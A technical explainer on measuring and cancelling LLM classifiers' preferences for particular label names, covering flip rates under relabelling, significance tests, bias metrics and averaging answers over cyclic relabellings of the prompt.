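Wang and colleagues reversed the five-grade scale for ten frontier models, first with greedy decoding and then at a temperature of 0.7. At 0.7, they also ran the same prompt twice to measure the noise. The table gives the percentage of the 200 sentences from the film-review dataset SST-5 whose grade changed after translation, and the average number of hidden tokens each model generated before its one-digit answer.

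| Model | Scale reversed, greedy | Same prompt repeated, 0.7 | Scale reversed, 0.7 | p-value | Hidden tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.5 | 0.0 | 10.5 | < 0.001 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 5.0 | 16.5 | < 0.001 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 19.5 | 6.0 | 18.5 | < 0.001 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19.5 | 6.0 | 18.5 | < 0.001 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0 | 4.5 | 13.0 | 0.001 | 126 |
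| GPT-5.4 | 8.5 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 0.022 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.0 | 16.0 | 21.0 | 0.067 | 268 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9.5 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 0.240 | 332 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.0 | 13.5 | 15.5 | 0.298 | 512 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16.5 | 13.0 | 14.5 | 0.338 | 156 |

The p-value comes from a one-sided McNemar test, which uses only the sentences that flipped in one comparison and not in the other. If reversing the scale had no effect of its own, these sentences would divide about evenly between the two comparisons. For example, if 18 sentences flipped only after the reversal and 6 only after the repeat, the p-value would be about 0.01.

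In the first six models, reversing the scale clearly changed more grades than repeating the run did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the clearest example, because it gave the same 200 grades in two runs but changed 21 of them when the scale was reversed.

The label assignment may still affect the other four models. Reversing the scale added 5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same as for GPT-5.4, but DeepSeek's noise floor was 16% rather than 5%, which makes the difference harder to distinguish from chance. For the remaining three models the excess was 1.5 or 2 points, too small to detect with 200 sentences. If a fifth of the sentences flip in only one of the two comparisons, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points. Reliably detecting an excess of 2 points would take around 3,000 sentences.

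The bias is well established in six of the ten models and only plausible in the other four. Wang and colleagues argue that the greedy runs establish it in all ten, because greedy decoding is deterministic and none of the confidence intervals for the flip rates includes zero. But the runs may not have been deterministic, since the requests went through a gateway that could pass them to different providers, and Kim and colleagues' grading experiment found plenty of disagreement between identical runs at temperature zero. The confidence intervals don't rule out noise either, because an interval of this type excludes zero as soon as a single sentence flips. A second greedy run of the same prompt would have settled whether the flips were noise.

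Those four models also generated the most hidden text, 156 to 512 tokens per answer, although the prompt asked for only the label. Each sampled token can change the answer, so hidden reasoning may raise the noise floor. Gemini 3.1 Pro fits this explanation less well, because it generated 126 hidden tokens per answer but had little noise. With a noise floor of 13% to 16%, about one input in seven gets a different grade when the prompt is unchanged, so it makes sense for anyone building a classifier on such a model to address the noise before worrying about label names.

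The number of classes also affects the flip rate. When Wang and colleagues merged the five grades into three or two for a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, the label-order flip rate fell by 16 to 17 points. With fewer grades, fewer sentences lie near a boundary, so the flip rate on a five-grade task is a poor predictor of a two-class filter's flip rate.

### Numbers have an order of their own

The flips in this experiment may come from a scoring convention rather than a preference for a particular number. People usually give the best things the highest score, and this convention is common in training data, so a model may sometimes follow it even when 1 is defined as "very positive". It then answers 5 for an enthusiastic sentence and 1 for a hostile one under both scales. Both sentences flip, and the flips exceed the noise floor, although the model favours neither 1 nor 5 overall. Wang and colleagues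 report how many grades changed but not which numbers the models kept, so their main results cannot distinguish this habit from a label preference.

One of their side experiments suggests that the convention matters. They shortened the prompt for Qwen3-8B to a bare instruction to classify the sentiment, so only the demonstrations showed which end of the scale was positive. The label-order flip rate rose by an average of 49 percentage points, though the rise varied a lot. Replacing the numbers with the letters A to E, or with Option_1 to Option_5, changed the flip rate by about 3 points or less. This doesn't rule out an effect of the convention, because those names also have a familiar order.

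The experiments on grading texts have the same difficulty. Kim and colleagues found that reversing the scale changed more grades than repeating the run did, by over 2 points, in 30 of 35 combinations of model and task. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), changing other features of a rating scale moved about one text in five to a different category. Switching between scales with and without negative numbers moved 16.3% of texts on ordinal scales, so the choice of numbers can affect the category even when the high end still means "more".

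Splitting the flipped inputs by their true class helps distinguish the two explanations. A model biased towards A will repeat A on both favourable and unfavourable reviews, whereas a model that keeps using the letters with their original meanings will mostly repeat A on favourable reviews and B on unfavourable ones. The test therefore needs a balanced sample. If 80% of the reviews were favourable, the second model would repeat A far more often than B and would appear biased towards A.

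### How flip rate and skew combine

Many studies report a single bias score instead of these two numbers. To compute a common one, they pool the answers from all runs, work out each label name's share, and take the standard deviation of the shares. Ok and colleagues proved that this score equals the flip rate multiplied by the skew. Their proof concerns multiple-choice options that rotate under fixed letters, but the arithmetic is the same for label names that rotate among classes.

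Consider an input that does not flip. The model chooses the same class in all K runs, and that class bears each name once, so each name gets exactly one of the K answers. Such inputs contribute a share of 1/K to every name and cannot make the pooled shares uneven. Let F be the flip rate, f the share of all answers that go to a given name, and g that name's share among the flipped inputs. Then

```
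f       = (1 - F) × 1/K  +  F × g
f - 1/K = F × (g - 1/K)
SD(f)   = F × SD(g)
```

where SD is the standard deviation across the names, and SD(g) is the skew. In the invented example, Model Y answered A 236 times out of 400, or 59%, and B the other 41%. The standard deviation of these two shares is 0.09, which is 0.20 × 0.45.

A model with a flip rate of 90% and a skew of 0.10 would also score 0.09. It would be nearly useless as a classifier, while Model Y gives a consistent answer for four reviews out of five. Among the open models that Ok and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on a test of physical common sense and Llama-3.2-3B on a test of logic had almost the same pooled score, despite opposite combinations of flip rate and skew.

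The two factors also seem to have different sources. Across all the models and benchmarks, the flip rate fell strongly as accuracy rose (a rank correlation of −0.95), while the skew fell only weakly (−0.33). Flips were most common on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities, whereas the skew followed each model's separately measured preference for certain letters. A remedy can therefore reduce one factor and have little effect on the other.

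When asked which type of energy a radiator gives off, Phi-3-mini answered A in all four rotations of the options. It was right only when "heat" was option A. In the other three rotations, it still gave "heat" a probability between 32% and 44%, so it was uncertain enough for a modest preference for A to decide the answer.

The link between flips and accuracy is partly arithmetic. An input that flips gets at least one wrong answer in K runs, so the flip rate cannot exceed K times the error rate. A four-class model (K = 4) that is right 98% of the time can flip on at most 8% of inputs. A low flip rate on an easy test set is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low on harder inputs.

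The factorisation holds only if each class is given each name equally often. Reversing a five-grade scale breaks this condition because the middle grade is 3 in both runs. A model that correctly calls many sentences neutral will therefore produce many 3s and appear to favour that number. Running all five rotations restores the balance, but four of them put the grades out of order, for example as 3, 4, 5, 1, 2.

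### Measures that use a single label assignment

Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, measured label preference without any relabelling, on 279 tasks and ten open models with 7 to 40 billion parameters. They used two measures, one based on probabilities and the other on outcomes:

```
BiasScore = 1/2 × (sum over the K names of |average probability - 1/K|)
RSD       = standard deviation of the accuracies by class / overall accuracy
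```

The average probability in the first formula gives each true class equal weight, so an unbalanced sample does not distort it. RSD stands for relative standard deviation.

BiasScore and RSD can each miss a bias that the other detects. Suppose a model gives the first of two names a probability of 0.55 on every input. Its BiasScore is only 0.05, but it always answers with the first name, so it gets every input of one class right and every input of the other wrong, which gives an RSD of 1 on a balanced test set. Suppose another model gives the first name a probability of 0.95 on inputs of the first class and 0.40 on inputs of the second. All its answers are right and its RSD is zero, but its BiasScore is 0.175. Its preference for the first name causes no errors here, but could decide the answer on harder inputs.

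The models that Reif and Schwartz tested had an average RSD of 0.6 or more with zero or two demonstrations, and still around 0.4 with eight. In a balanced two-class task with 70% accuracy overall, an RSD of 0.4 means the model gets 98% of one class right and 42% of the other. Instruction tuning lowered the RSD but often raised the BiasScore.

The choice of demonstrations greatly affected the measured bias. Reif and Schwartz tried five sets of eight demonstrations per task with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The average RSD was 0.35 with the least biased set for each task and 1.10 with the most biased. Because a test result is specific to the prompt as well as the model, it is worth running the test with several sets of demonstrations.

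Neither measure can distinguish a preference for a label name from difficulty with a class. Unfavourable reviews may be harder to classify, perhaps because many are sarcastic, and a model would then do worse on them whatever their label. Comparing the accuracy of each class under both label assignments separates the two explanations. If accuracy is still low on the unfavourable reviews after the swap, the class is hard, but if it is now low on the favourable reviews instead, the name is the cause.

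### When a strong preference looks like stability

A classifier that answers A to everything is stable under most tests, because rewording the instruction, reordering the demonstrations or repeating the prompt doesn't change its predictions. A label preference can therefore hide a model's sensitivity to the prompt. In *On the Relation between Sensitivity and Accuracy in In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) varied the instructions and the order of the demonstrations for two older models, GPT-J and GPT-Neo, on ten classification datasets. Correcting the output for label preference made predictions change about twice as often on average, and 2.8 times as often in the most extreme case.

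A strong, constant preference for one label can keep the answer the same when the demonstrations are reordered. Suppose the preference adds 4 to the log-odds of A over B, and reordering shifts them by up to 1 in either direction. A review that would otherwise have log-odds of +0.5 now has +4.5, so reordering leaves it between +3.5 and +5.5, and the answer stays A. Without the preference, the log-odds would range from −0.5 to +1.5, and the answer could change.

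With two classes, swapping the labels exposes a model that always answers A, because its predicted class changes on every input. Relying on the other tests alone risks missing this bias.

After the same correction, Chen and colleagues found that predictions that changed easily were less likely to be right, with average correlations between −0.28 and −0.40. Using this to decide when a model should withhold its answer worked better than using the model's own probabilities. They did not test relabelling, but the results of Ok and colleagues make it likely that predictions that flip under a relabelling are also more often wrong. Sending the inputs behind those predictions to a person is a reasonable use of the test in a working classifier.

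Consistent answers still need checking against correct labels. Song and colleagues sent Jev each question eight times, and when all eight answers matched, the answer was right in only 54% to 55% of cases.

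## Relabelling in rotation and averaging: the procedure and what it cancels

An engineer who runs each input under K label assignments to check for a preference among label names can use the same runs to reduce its effect. The engineer translates the answers back to the original classes, averages the K results for each class, and picks the class with the highest average. Across the K runs, each class is given the name the model is most biased towards once and the name it is most biased against once.

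### The procedure

1. Write the prompt once, with its demonstrations in a fixed order, and number both the classes and the names from 1 to K.
2. Make K versions of it. In version m, counting from 0 to K − 1, class i gets name number 1 + ((i − 1 + m) mod K), so each class moves on by one name per version and returns to the first name after the last. As in the test for a preference, the change covers the list and every demonstration.
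3. Run all K versions on the input. In each one, read the probabilities of the names at the answer position and rescale them to add up to one.
4. In each version, assign every name's probability to the class that bore the name there.
5. Combine the K results for each class by averaging the probabilities, by averaging their logarithms and rescaling, or by counting which class won most versions.

In *ChorusTIC*, Fang, Xie and colleagues (2026) use the same shift formula in a model that classifies time series, such as sensor readings, from labelled examples. They relabel all the examples together, undo the shift in the output and average the raw scores. This is equivalent to averaging log-probabilities, because within each relabelled version the two differ by the same constant for every class.

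These are the three versions for a shop that sorts its customers' messages:

```
VERSION 0
Labels: A = complaint, B = question, C = praise.
Message: The lamp arrived broken.    Label: A
Message: Do you ship to Norway?      Label: B
Message: Lovely packaging!           Label: C
Message: Where is my parcel?         Label:

VERSION 1
Labels: A = praise, B = complaint, C = question.
Message: The lamp arrived broken.    Label: B
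Message: Do you ship to Norway?      Label: C
Message: Lovely packaging!           Label: A
Message: Where is my parcel?         Label:

VERSION 2
Labels: A = question, B = praise, C = complaint.
Message: The lamp arrived broken.    Label: C
Message: Do you ship to Norway?      Label: A
Message: Lovely packaging!           Label: B
Message: Where is my parcel?         Label:
```

The letters stay in alphabetical order in the list while the classes move, so each class also appears in each position once. If the classes stayed in place and only the letters moved, "complaint" would come first in all three versions, and averaging would not cancel any advantage of coming first.

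The procedure is meant for names without a meaning of their own, not for pairs like Positive and Negative.

Before rescaling in step 3, it helps to treat capital and small letters as the same name and add up their probabilities, as *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) does. It also helps to record the names' total probability before rescaling. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyJev Technical Report*, found a fault in one model's prompt template this way, because the total was 0.000 even though the rescaled answers looked plausible. If a service returns only text, repeated sampling can estimate the probabilities. Zheng and colleagues drew 100 answers per prompt from GPT-3.5 and used the share of each letter.

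### Mistakes that cancel the answer

The most common mistakes in this procedure cancel the model's judgement, either along with its label preference or instead of it. Suppose a program changes the list of labels but leaves the letters from version 0 in the demonstrations. A model that follows the demonstrations will answer A to every complaint in all three versions. The program translates A as "complaint", then "praise", then "question", so each class gets about a third of the averaged probability.

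Forgetting to translate the letters back into categories before averaging has a similar effect. A model that recognises a complaint perfectly answers A, B and C in the three versions, so averaging by letter gives each letter a third. This averaging cancels the model's judgement and leaves only any preference it has for certain letters.

A third mistake is to undo the shift in the wrong direction. A test on a two-class task cannot detect this error, because a swap is its own reverse. With three classes, the same complaint is assigned to a different class in each of the three versions. It is safer to store, for each version, a small table showing which class each name stands for, and to use it both to write the prompt and to read the answer.

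All three mistakes push the averages towards 1/K, so a few very easy inputs are enough to reveal them. If a model is confident about an obvious complaint in each version but the average is close to a third for every class, the program probably has a bug.

### A preference that adds a fixed amount

How much of a preference the averaging removes depends on how the preference enters the probabilities. In the simplest case, each name gains or loses a fixed amount:

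```
p_m(i) = q_i + d_n
```

Here p_m(i) is the probability of class i in version m, q_i is the probability it would have without any preference, and d_n is the amount for the name n that the class bears in that version. The probabilities add up to one with or without the preference, so the amounts d_1 to d_K must add up to zero. Over the full cycle, class i receives each amount once:

```
mean of p_m(i) = q_i + (d_1 + ... + d_K)/K = q_i
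```

Averaging the probabilities therefore removes the preference exactly, as Samanta and colleagues prove for multiple-choice questions. Suppose the probability of "favourable" for a review would be 0.6 without the preference, and the preference adds 0.2 to the label called A and subtracts 0.2 from the label called B. "Favourable" gets 0.8 when it is called A and 0.4 when it is called B, and the mean is 0.6.

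The same runs also measure the model's preference for each name. Averaging by name instead of by class gives 1/K + d_n, because each name has stood for every class once. In this example, A gets a probability of 0.8 in one version and 0.6 in the other. The mean is 0.7, which is one half plus the 0.2 that A gains from the preference.

Adding a fixed amount cannot be right for all inputs, because a review that should get a probability of 0.9 would get 1.1 under the name A. It can at best approximate the effect of the name for inputs on which the language model is unsure.

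### A preference that multiplies

A fixed change in a name's raw score is more plausible, because raw scores have no upper limit. Adding a constant to the score multiplies the name's probability by a constant factor before rescaling:

```
p_m(i) = q_i × r_n / Z_m
```

where r_n is the strength of the preference for name n and Z_m is the number that makes the probabilities in version m add up to one. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

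```
log p_m(i)         = log q_i + log r_n - log Z_m
mean of log p_m(i) = log q_i + (log r_1 + ... + log r_K)/K - mean of log Z_m
```

The last two terms in the second line are the same for every class, so they cancel when the results are rescaled to sum to one, leaving exactly q_i. Zhang and colleagues give this derivation and note that averaging the probabilities does not recover q_i in the same way, because Z_m differs between versions and so distorts each version's probabilities by a different factor before they are averaged.

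An invented two-class example shows the difference. A review should get 0.6 for "favourable" and 0.4 for "unfavourable", and the model's label bias is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B.

| | Favourable before rescaling | Unfavourable before rescaling | Probability of favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable is A | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.857 |
| Favourable is B | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.273 |
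| Mean of the probabilities | | | 0.565 |
| Mean of the log-probabilities, rescaled | | | 0.600 |

Voting produces a tie because the model answers A both times. Averaging the logs of the probabilities recovers the 0.6, while averaging the probabilities gives a value too close to one half.

With two classes the log mean is easy to compute from the label log-odds. Let L0 be the log-odds of A over B when A means "favourable", and L1 the same number when A means "unfavourable". Then

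```
log-odds of favourable, without the preference = (L0 - L1)/2
preference for A, in log-odds                  = (L0 + L1)/2
```

For a lukewarm review with L0 = +0.9 and L1 = +0.1, the corrected log-odds are +0.4, which give a probability of about 0.60 for "favourable". The preference for A is +0.5.

With only two classes, the two averages always give the same winner. Let p and p' be the two probabilities of "favourable". Their mean is above one half when p + p' is above 1. The log mean is higher for "favourable" than for the other class when p × p' is larger than (1 − p) × (1 − p'), which simplifies to the same condition. This result holds whatever kind of preference produced the probabilities.

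The size of the probability is another matter. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, study language models that judge which of two answers is better, where the order of the answers plays the part of the label assignment. They prove that a constant preference always pulls the mean of the probabilities towards one half:

```
mean - 1/2 = (q - 1/2) × (1 - t²)/(1 - u²t²)
```

where q is the undistorted probability of one option, u is the difference between the two undistorted probabilities and t is the difference between the two preference strengths. In the review example u is 0.2 and t is 0.6, so the distance from one half shrinks from 0.1 to 0.065. The shrinkage can be much stronger. If a review deserves 0.9 and the model prefers A by 0.99 to 0.01, the mean is only 0.54. A classifier that passes every case below 0.8 to a person would pass this one on, although the evidence in the review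 was clear.

Zheng and colleagues averaged probabilities over rotated answer options and found the result much flatter than the original predictions. They suggest that each rotation acts like a separate expert and that the mixture is more cautious. A constant preference may account for part of the flattening, since it would flatten the average even if every rotation contained the same judgement.

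### Why three classes are harder than two

With three or more classes, the mean probability can be highest for the wrong class. Suppose the correct probabilities for "Where is my parcel?" are 0.44 for complaint, 0.46 for question and 0.10 for praise, and the model's bias towards the letters A, B and C is 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. These numbers are invented, and the bias is deliberately extreme.

| | A | B | C | Complaint | Question | Praise |
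|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 0 | 0.903 | 0.094 | 0.002 | 0.903 | 0.094 | 0.002 |
| Version 1 | 0.671 | 0.295 | 0.034 | 0.295 | 0.034 | 0.671 |
| Version 2 | 0.969 | 0.021 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.969 | 0.021 |
| Mean of the probabilities | 0.848 | 0.137 | 0.016 | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.231 |
| Mean of the log-probabilities, rescaled | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.440 | 0.460 | 0.100 |

"Question" should rank first, but averaging the probabilities puts "complaint" first. Averaging the log probabilities instead restores the original numbers, and averaging them by letter also recovers the model's preference among the letters. Zheng and colleagues use this by-letter average in PriDe, which estimates the preference on a few inputs and then corrects the rest without further relabelling.

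The error arises because the names move together. "Complaint" always has the letter just before that of "question" in the cycle, so the two classes get A and B, then B and C, then C and A. In version 1, "praise" has the favourite letter and "complaint" has the better of the remaining two. No version gives "question" the same advantage. The cycle balances the names of each class separately, but not the pairs of names that two classes have at the same time.

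Running all six possible assignments corrects this. The three missing assignments, which go through the classes in the opposite direction, have means of 0.362 for complaint, 0.409 for question and 0.229 for praise. Over all six, the means are 0.382, 0.387 and 0.230 respectively, so the correct class, question, has the highest mean by 0.005.

The full set always keeps the right order under a multiplicative preference, for any number of classes. To see why, pair each assignment with the one in which "question" and "complaint" swap names and everything else stays the same. Let r and s be the preferences for the two names, and let R be the total for all the other classes, which is equal in both assignments. Now compare the odds of each class when it bears the name with preference r:

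```
question:   q_question  × r / (q_complaint × s + R)
complaint:  q_complaint × r / (q_question  × s + R)
```

If "question" should get the higher probability, its odds are higher because they have the larger numerator and the smaller denominator. The same comparison works for the other name. So "question" does better than "complaint" over each pair of assignments taken together, and also in the average over all pairs.

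An ordinary preference is less likely to reverse the result. With strengths of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the means over the three versions are 0.439, 0.454 and 0.107, so "question" is chosen. Averaging the probabilities gives the wrong result when the preference is strong and the decision is close.

Counting votes does worst in the invented example, because the model answers A in every version and each class gets one vote. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, describe a real case of this kind. They asked a small Qwen model, with its weights stored at reduced precision, which items would be most useful at home during a power failure. It answered A in all four rotations of the options, so only one of its four answers was right. After translation, the right option (flashlights and extra batteries) had a mean probability of 0.38, against 0.24 for the next best. The model had slightly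 favoured the right option throughout, but only the probabilities preserved this information. Khan and colleagues chose the question to illustrate the mechanism, so it doesn't show how often averaging helps.

### What has to stay constant

Both derivations assume that the preference stays the same in all K versions. It need not be the same for every input, because the averaging is done separately for each one. Zheng and colleagues allow the preference to vary from one question to the next, provided that it does not change when the options move.

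Some preferences that depend on the input therefore cancel as well. For example, a model's tendency to answer 5 for enthusiastic reviews, whatever 5 stands for, affects some reviews more than others. But for any one review it favours the same digit in every version of the prompt, so the full cycle of relabellings spreads the preference over all the classes.

*Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) divides label bias into three parts, which helps show where the assumption is at risk. The first is a preference for the bare name, which exists without any prompt, and the second comes from associations between the names and words typical of the task. Neither depends directly on which class a name stands for. The third comes from the demonstrations, which relabelling changes. If the relabelled demonstrations create a different preference, the terms in the sum no longer match and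 some bias remains.

A bias can also follow the class instead of the name. In the three versions above, the last demonstration is always "Lovely packaging!", whose class is praise. A model with a recency bias favours C in version 0, A in version 1 and B in version 2, which all translate back to "praise". Averaging therefore does not reduce this bias. The same is true of a majority label bias when one class has more demonstrations than the others. Balancing the number of demonstrations per class and using several orders can reduce these biases.

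The derivations also assume that the model learns the task equally well in each version. If it learns "A = complaint" more easily than "C = complaint", q_i differs between versions, and the average mixes better judgements with worse ones.

With two classes, the multiplicative model fits any input, because any two log-odds can be split into a judgement and a preference. The model becomes testable with three classes, because each version provides two independent log-odds, six in all, while the judgement and the preference together have only four unknowns. An engineer can compute the judgement and the preference from the log means, predict the probabilities in each version and compare them with the observed ones. Large differences mean that the preference or the judgement changed between versions.

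The averages do not depend on which prompt counts as version 0, because a full cycle contains the same K prompts whichever one is chosen. This requires no assumptions. With two classes, the cycle includes every possible assignment, so the averaged classifier is equivariant to relabelling by construction. When Zhang and colleagues applied the procedure to a two-class task, reversing the options changed 18% of the answers before averaging and none afterwards. Averaging guarantees the second result, so it is not evidence that the averaged answers were right.

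### Cyclic, reversed, random and full sets

A builder can choose among several sets of relabellings, which differ in cost and in what they balance.

| Set | Prompts per input | 3 classes | 5 classes | 10 classes | What it balances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cycle | K | 3 | 5 | 10 | Each class bears each name once |
| The cycle and its reverse | 2K | 6 | 10 | 20 | The same, with the classes listed in both directions |
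| Random assignments | Any number | Any | Any | Any | Names and neighbours, but only on average |
| All assignments | K! | 6 | 120 | 3,628,800 | Every combination of names and classes |

Using every label order is practical only with a few classes. Zheng and colleagues used all 24 orders for questions with four options, but not all 120 for questions with five, because of the computation required. With three classes, the three rotations and their reversals make up all six orders. Adding the reversals takes three more prompts per input and ensures that the classes are ranked correctly under a multiplicative preference, even when the probabilities are averaged directly.

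One cycle does not balance which classes appear next to each other. With four classes in the list, class 2 comes directly after class 1 in three of the four versions, and class 3 never does. A model processes the entries in relation to one another, so an entry's neighbours may affect its score. If the model's preference depended only on names and positions, reversing the original list would not change the averaged answers. Zhang and colleagues tested this on eleven models and two tasks with 20 classes each, without demonstrations. Reversing the list still changed 13.8% of the averaged answers for customers' banking questions and 18.3% for newsgroup posts, compared with about 33% before averaging. Khan and colleagues compared a cycle with its reverse on multiple-choice questions, and the two averages gave different answers to 19% of them for one small model and 15% for another.

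Both derivations hold for any K assignments that give each class each name once, not only for the sets in the table. Some of these sets also balance which class follows which. For four classes, the list orders 1-2-4-3, 2-3-1-4, 3-4-2-1 and 4-1-3-2 put every class directly after every other class exactly once, and they need only four assignments, the same as an ordinary cycle. The gain may be small, since Zheng and colleagues found that other sets of this kind removed about as much bias as the cyclic one.

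Zhang and colleagues suggest sorting the options alphabetically before rotating them, so that the same options always produce the same prompts. Users who supply the same classes in different orders then get matching results. But sorting only fixes one order for everybody, and that order may still influence the answers. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the effect.

Random assignments are a poor choice when there are few classes. With two classes, two independent draws are identical half the time, and averaging them then removes none of the label preference. With three classes, three independent draws have only a 1 in 18 chance of forming a balanced set. The preference left in the log mean shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so four random prompts leave about half of it, whereas a full cycle of four classes leaves none if the assumption holds.

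Random sets become a better choice as K grows and a complete cycle takes too much compute. *Maya a1* (2026), a study of a model that chooses among listed options, uses all rotations for small numbers of options and random orders for large ones. For a task with 77 classes, ten random assignments would leave roughly a third of the preference and use about an eighth of the compute of the full cycle.

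A few-shot classifier can also avoid part of this computation, because its demonstrations stay the same from one input to the next. Many serving systems store the computation for the beginning of a prompt and reuse it. If the input comes last, the system can process the K relabelled beginnings once and store the results. Each new input then requires K short computations instead of K long ones.

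## How many relabellings to run and how to combine them

Each relabelling requires another run of the model, so an engineer needs to know how much each extra run improves the answers. The most detailed measurements come from Khan and colleagues, who kept the letters fixed in multiple-choice questions and reordered the answer options, so that each option's letter and position changed together, as each class's do in a cycle of relabelled prompts. But their prompts contained no demonstrations, so a few-shot classifier may gain more or less than their models did.

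The experiments used two small open models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, and 300 questions from each of four benchmarks: ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge (both science questions), MMLU, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. Each question appeared with its answer options in eight orders, the four rotations of the original list and the four rotations of its reverse. The table compares using a single order with averaging the probabilities over one set of four rotations, for models with ordinary 16-bit weights.

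| | 0.6B, one order | 0.6B, four orders | 1.7B, one order | 1.7B, four orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 49.4 | 54.8 | 67.4 | 71.2 |
| Flip rate (%) | 42 | 19 | 28 | 15 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.182 | 0.032 | 0.240 | 0.084 |

Before rounding, accuracy rose by 5.3 points in the smaller model and 3.8 in the larger one. The second order alone accounted for 3.5 of those points in the smaller model and 3.2 in the larger one.

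To measure the flip rate in this table, Khan and colleagues compared answers under one order from the original cycle with answers under one from the reversed cycle and recorded how often they differed. Counting every question whose answer changed anywhere among the eight orders instead gives 77% and 55%. For the averaged answers, they compared the mean over one cycle with the mean over the other.

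### When the third and fourth orders still help

The benefit of running more orders depends on how strongly the model prefers a letter. Khan and colleagues also tested copies of the models with weights rounded to fewer bits, which saves memory. Rounding to 6 bits did no measurable harm. At 4 bits, the smaller model answered A 78% of the time. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Orders averaged | 0.6B, 6 bits | 0.6B, 4 bits | 1.7B, 6 bits | 1.7B, 4 bits |
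|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.2 | 35.1 | 68.3 | 61.8 |
| 2 | 53.6 | 40.4 | 70.6 | 64.8 |
| 3 | 54.9 | 44.5 | 71.4 | 65.6 |
| 4 | 55.9 | 47.8 | 72.0 | 66.8 |

In the 4-bit copy of the smaller model, the fourth order still added more than 3 points, because each new order assigned the letter the model was biased towards to a different option. The other three copies had weaker letter biases and gained most from the second order.

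For averaging to give a large gain, the model must both have a strong letter preference and know something about the answer. With 16-bit weights, the smaller model's letter preference was about equally strong on all four benchmarks, but averaging added 9 points on ARC-Easy, where the model scored 65% with a single order, and only 2.5 on MMLU, where it scored 40%. The larger model gained 7 points on HellaSwag, where it had a clear letter preference, and 1 point on ARC-Challenge, where it had almost none. These figures are rough because each benchmark had only 300 questions, but they suggest that averaging helps little if the model is near chance or already uses the label names evenly.

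### Where the better confidence calibration comes from

Expected calibration error groups answers by the probability the model gave them and averages the gap between that probability and the share of right answers. Both models were overconfident. With one order, the smaller model gave its answers an average probability of 68% and was right 49% of the time. After averaging over four orders, the figures were 58% and 55%.

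Confidence fell by about 10 points and accuracy rose by about 5, so roughly two thirds of the improvement in calibration came from lower confidence. In the larger model the share was about three quarters. Averaging flattens the probabilities, which helps an overconfident model but could harm one whose probabilities were already accurate. The flattening went too far in the 4-bit copy of the smaller model, whose averaged answers had a mean probability of 39% although 48% of them were right. It is therefore worth checking the averaged probabilities against labelled examples before relying on them.

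### Mean probability, mean log-probability or majority vote

Khan and colleagues compared three ways of combining the four orders: averaging the probabilities, averaging their logarithms, and taking a majority vote, with ties broken by the mean probability. The choice made almost no difference to accuracy. In the 4-bit models, where averaging over orders mattered most, the three methods differed by at most about half a point, well within the margin of error.

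The rules differed more in how stable they made the answers. For the 4-bit copy of the smaller model, the original and reversed cycles disagreed on 27.1% of questions with mean log-probabilities, 31.0% with mean probabilities and 32.7% with votes. Mean log-probabilities gave the least disagreement in all eight combinations of model and precision that had not fallen to chance. This fits the theory that a preference multiplies the probabilities, because averaging the logarithms would remove such a preference exactly.

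With the log mean, unlike the other two rules, one very low probability can make a class lose even if it scores well everywhere else. Suppose a classifier with four classes gives "complaint" a probability of 0.8 in three versions of the prompt and 0.001 in the fourth, while "question" gets 0.15 in the first three and 0.9 in the fourth. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.60 for "complaint" and 0.34 for "question", and "complaint" also wins the vote by three to one. The geometric means, which rank the classes in the same way as the mean logarithms, are 0.15 and 0.23, so "question" wins because of the fourth version alone. That version's result may reflect a strong bias that the log mean rightly cancels, or it may just be an error on one prompt.

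A related problem arises with services that return probabilities for only the most likely tokens. If a label name is not among them, there is no log probability to average, so the program has to assume some small probability for that name. The result can depend on the assumed value, so it is worth checking whether other values change the predictions.

Voting needs only the model's written answers, but with two classes it ties whenever swapping the labels changes the predicted class. Sampling several answers under each assignment can break the tie. If the model chooses "favourable" in five of five samples when that class is labelled A, and in two of five when it is labelled B, the mean share is 0.7 and the combined prediction is "favourable", although ten samples give only a rough estimate.

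For most classifiers, averaging log-probabilities is a sensible default when reliable probabilities are available for every label name. Averaging the probabilities themselves is safer when some are missing or when one unusual run could distort the combined result.

### Agreement between runs as a sign of correctness

The K runs also show how consistent the model's answers are. Khan and colleagues measured consistency as the share of the four orders whose answer matched the averaged answer, and tested whether this share separated right answers from wrong ones. They used the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUROC is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one.

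| Signal | 0.6B, 16 bits | 0.6B, 4 bits | 1.7B, 16 bits | 1.7B, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability, one order | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Agreement among four orders | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Top probability, mean of four orders | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Agreement between runs was much more informative than a single run's probability in the 4-bit copy of the smaller model, whose probability for the letter A depended little on the question. Agreement was only slightly more informative in the other models. The averaged probability did at least as well as agreement throughout, so there is no reason to count agreeing runs if the probabilities are available. Counting is useful when the service returns only text, though four runs can sort the answers into only a few groups.

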